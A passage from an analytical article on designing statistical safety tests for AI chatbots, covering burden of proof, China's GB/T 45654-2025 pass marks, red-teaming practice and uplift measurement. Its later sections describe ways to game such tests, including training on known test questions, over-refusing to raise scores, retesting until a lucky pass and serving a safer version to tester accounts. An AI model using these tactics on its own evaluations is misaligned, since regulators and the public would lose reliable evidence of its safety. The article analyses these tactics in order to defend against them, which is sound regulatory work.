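If the developer must prove compliance, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1.5% fails the test nearly three times in four, even though it complies with the limit. If the regulator must instead prove a violation, a chatbot that exceeds the limit with a true rate of 3% passes half the time.

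More testing reduces both mistakes, and the party with the burden of proof has a reason to pay for it. If the estimate stayed at 1.7%, the developer would need about 1,200 testers instead of 200 to bring the upper end below 2%. It would also have to check the judge more thoroughly, because uncertainty about false alarms alone would keep the upper end above 2%.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that in studies of dangerous AI capabilities, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. They also reject "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, and ask researchers to show that any effect lies within bounds set in advance. In the medicines case, this would put the burden of proof on the developer.

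That burden also has drawbacks. Small companies may be unable to afford 1,200 testers, and blocking a chatbot harms patients if they would rely on worse advice without it. One compromise is to require the developer to prove compliance before release, and the regulator to prove a breach before withdrawing a service that people already use. The regulator may not want to wait for that proof if the advice could kill someone.

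The regulator can also weigh the two mistakes directly. Let *P* be the probability that the true rate is above the limit, and suppose that clearing an unsafe chatbot is *c* times as bad as blocking a compliant one. Clearing the chatbot has an expected cost of *Pc* and blocking it a cost of 1 − *P*, so blocking is better when

*P* > 1 / (1 + *c*).

If all failure rates seemed equally likely before the test, *P* is about 21% here. The regulator should therefore block the chatbot if it considers wrongly clearing the chatbot at least four times as bad as wrongly blocking it.

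### Writing the rule before the test

A regulator should publish the limit and the burden of proof before testing, because if it chooses either after seeing the interval, it can reach whichever verdict it prefers. It should also publish the number of conversations and the consequence of each possible result, including an inconclusive one. After an inconclusive result, for example, the chatbot might have to refer every question about combining medicines to a pharmacist until the regulator has tested it once more with 400 new testers.

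Some test plans contain methods that would help people misuse a chatbot. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep such plans in restricted archives and have independent experts review them before anyone collects data. Auditors could then check that nobody had changed the rule, without the public learning the methods.

### China's pass marks

China has put numerical pass marks into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, lists 31 types of risk. They include subversion of state power, discrimination, copyright infringement and harm to people's health. Developers build banks of test questions and draw random samples from them:

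| Test | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 judged by software | At least 90% acceptable in both |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% requirement is in the main text of the standard, and the sample sizes and two refusal limits are in an appendix of reference methods. The earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, had the same pass marks but required three samples of 1,000, judged by people, by keyword searches and by classifiers.

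Press reports sometimes confuse the tests. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) applies the 95% refusal rule to the bank of 2,000 questions, but the rule is for the separate bank of 500.

The 90% rule looks only at the estimate, so borderline systems pass or fail largely by luck. In a random sample of 1,000, a system passes if at most 100 answers are unacceptable. The table shows how often that would happen if the samples were independent and the judges made no mistakes:

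| True failure rate | Passes one sample | Passes both samples in the 2025 standard | Passes all three in the 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 88% | 77% | 67% |
| 10% | 53% | 28% | 15% |
| 11% | 17% | 3% | Under 1% |
| 12% | 3% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Dropping one sample therefore made the test easier for borderline systems, although the pass mark stayed at 90%. A regulator using a single sample could put the burden of proof on the developer by allowing at most 84 unacceptable answers instead of 100. A system with a true failure rate of 10% would then pass only about 5% of the time, but one with a rate of 9% would pass only 27% of the time. Developers would have to aim for a rate of about 7%, at which a system would pass 96% of the time.

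The rule also gives every failure the same weight. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 about endangering someone's physical or mental health, so a sample of 1,000 might include ten. A chatbot could give dangerous answers to all ten, answer everything else acceptably and score 99%. A regulator concerned about medicines would need a separate pass mark for questions about them, and many more of those questions.

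### Passing without becoming safer

The Chinese standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it. This is a reasonable way to fix faults, but a model can learn those questions without becoming safer on others. Suppose it fails on 1% of the questions it has trained on and 15% of new ones. If half the test questions are new, the model's overall failure rate is 8%, and it will almost certainly pass. Specialised agencies already coach Chinese companies for the test, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by 9to5Mac.

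Larger question banks are harder to memorize. In July 2024, companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, according to another *Journal* report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. But size doesn't help much if the developer writes the questions and trains the model on all of them.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, also runs its own tests. In 2024, lawyers said that companies gave the authorities test accounts before launch and that the authorities didn't publish the questions they asked, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Keeping the questions secret prevents companies from training on them, but it can leave companies unsure what to fix. One company failed the first round for reasons it didn't understand and passed later after guesswork, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed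 by Euronews (2024). The medicines regulator could publish its rule and the subjects in advance but write new questions for each test. After the verdict, it could show the developer the failures and stop using those questions.

A developer can also improve its score by making the chatbot refuse more often. China's 5% limit on refusals is a sensible defence. It applies only to questions the model should answer, although a *Financial Times* report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* describes it as applying to all questions. But a chatbot could refuse every health question and still pass, because the bank of 500 needs just 20 of them. If it refused those 20 and answered the rest, its refusal rate would be 4%. The medicines regulator avoids this problem by measuring unhelpful refusals on medicines questions alone.

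If the developer recruits the testers, it can choose people unlikely to find failures, such as only native English speakers in the earlier example. Someone other than the developer should therefore fill the quotas for each group.

Retesting is harder to prevent because it is often legitimate. Developers should be able to try again after fixing a fault, but retesting also lets an unchanged system pass by luck. A system with a true failure rate of 11% passes a single sample 17% of the time and has about a 60% chance of passing at least once in five tries. If the regulator combines all five samples, the system passes about 1% of the time. Every test therefore needs a registration number before it starts, and the regulator should combine results for an unchanged version.

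China doesn't publish failed filings, and according to Bit Wise, companies can't really fail, since they adjust the model and try again. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Without the number of attempts, outsiders can't tell how many of these systems were safe and how many passed only because their companies kept trying.

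Finally, a developer can change the chatbot after it passes. The Chinese standard requires developers to reassess a model after "important" updates, but its clause on updates doesn't define "important". A small change to the hidden instructions that the developer considers routine could make a chatbot much more likely to discuss doses. The regulator should tie its approval to a specific version and require notice of any change to the model, the instructions or the filters. It can then run unannounced automated tests to check for unreported changes.

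### When the test becomes a formality

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Eleven described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four said it started just before release. By then, a serious finding could mean redesigning the product and missing the launch date.

Two testers described being pressured even though they worked for outside firms hired to test other companies' products. One recalled that by the fifth day of an exercise, his boss had hinted that the testers should let the defenders win. The other had broken into the systems behind a weather-forecasting product, and said that furious managers ordered the team to stop.

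Some organisations treated the regulator's minimum as their goal. One expert received a government list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use them. An engineer at an online shop said her company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in its industry, since regulators would probably notice only the least compliant. The company thought being the safest would give customers a worse experience.

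Red teams also tended to have little power. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

These accounts show how a test can become less effective, but not how often this happens. The researchers recruited the 17 participants through social networks and referrals. Five worked at universities, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Other accounts were more positive. For example, one company developing a therapy chatbot arranged for counsellors to support test users who showed signs of distress.

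Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development and more research on users. That would help with exploration, but the final measurement has to come late because it must cover the version people will use. The developer should therefore leave time between the measurement and the launch, so a failed test can still delay the product.

### Who should run the test

The medicines regulator could run the test itself or appoint an outside organisation. The people who decide whether the chatbot passes shouldn't work for the developer or depend on it for their next contract. The developer could pay into a fund that the regulator uses to hire the testers. The developer could also correct factual errors in the report, but it shouldn't be able to change the verdict or stop publication.

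An ordinary account is enough to hold the test conversations. To interpret them, the testers also need:

- a fixed version of the chatbot and notice of any changes;
- an assurance that the developer won't suspend their accounts or give them special treatment;
- the shares of different kinds of conversation in real traffic;
- an older version with a known fault, to check that the test can detect it.

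If the developer knows which accounts belong to testers, it could give those accounts a safer version of the model. The regulator should therefore run some of the test conversations from ordinary accounts and compare the results.

Existing rules provide only part of this arrangement. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the fee for the yearly audit can't depend on the result, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. The EU's Code of Practice also expects outside evaluators, but it is voluntary. In China, TC260's 2024 document let developers assess themselves or hire a third party. Three managers, including the company's legal representative, had to sign an in-house assessment. Signatures make it easier to hold someone responsible for a false report, but they don't make the assessment independent.

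### What the report must disclose

Vaccaro and colleagues complain that developers often reduce red-teaming to a few lines in a system card, which leaves outsiders little chance of repeating it. Another team could repeat the medicines test if the report gave:

- the limit, the burden of proof and the date on which the regulator fixed them;
- the chatbot's version and settings, and the dates of testing;
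- the definition of a failure, with the borderline cases;
- the number of testers, how the organisers recruited and paid them, and their instructions;
- the scenarios, and how the organisers assigned them;
- the numbers of conversations planned, completed and excluded, with reasons;
- the judges' training, error rates and split verdicts;
- the failures in each scenario and approach, and how they were spread among testers;
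- the method used to calculate the interval;
- all earlier tests of the same version, including failed ones;
- who paid for the test, and any part the developer played in it.

The regulator can leave out of the public report any details that would help people misuse the chatbot or allow the developer to train on the scenarios. It can give these details to an independent team, which could repeat a random part of the test and publish its own failure rate.

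### How much harm the chatbot adds

Even a severe failure may add little harm if the user could easily have found the same dangerous information elsewhere. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure uplift, meaning how much an AI system increases people's ability to cause harm beyond what they can do with ordinary tools. They say red-team reports rarely include this comparison. Their proposed experiment has three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The uplift is

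*U* = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it.

If 2% of people can complete a harmful task with ordinary tools and 10% can do so with the chatbot, *U* is 5. If nobody can do it without the chatbot, the ratio is infinite, and the researchers treat this as a warning that the chatbot has given people a new capability.

The ratio is 5 even if the share of people who succeed rises only from 1 in a million without the chatbot to 5 in a million with it, so the report should give both shares. The ratio is infinite if nobody succeeds without the chatbot, but in a small study that can be due to chance. If none of 20 people succeeds without it, as many as 14% of such people might still be able to.

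The paper by Vaccaro and colleagues is a proposal and reports no new experiment. Researchers can't ethically ask people to carry out dangerous tasks, so they would have to use safer substitutes, and success at a substitute may not predict success at the real task. Such studies can also take months, while models change much faster. The paper suggests using benchmark scores to predict the uplift of new models but doesn't show that this works.

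Their proposal concerns people who want to cause harm, but the medicines regulator can make a similar comparison for patients. It could randomly give some people the chatbot and others only the packet leaflet and a search engine, then ask everyone what they would take in a hypothetical case. If 3% of the people without the chatbot chose an unsafe dose and 2% of those with it did, the chatbot would have reduced mistakes despite its failures. If only 0.5% of the people without it chose an unsafe dose, the same 2% would mean the chatbot had quadrupled the risk.
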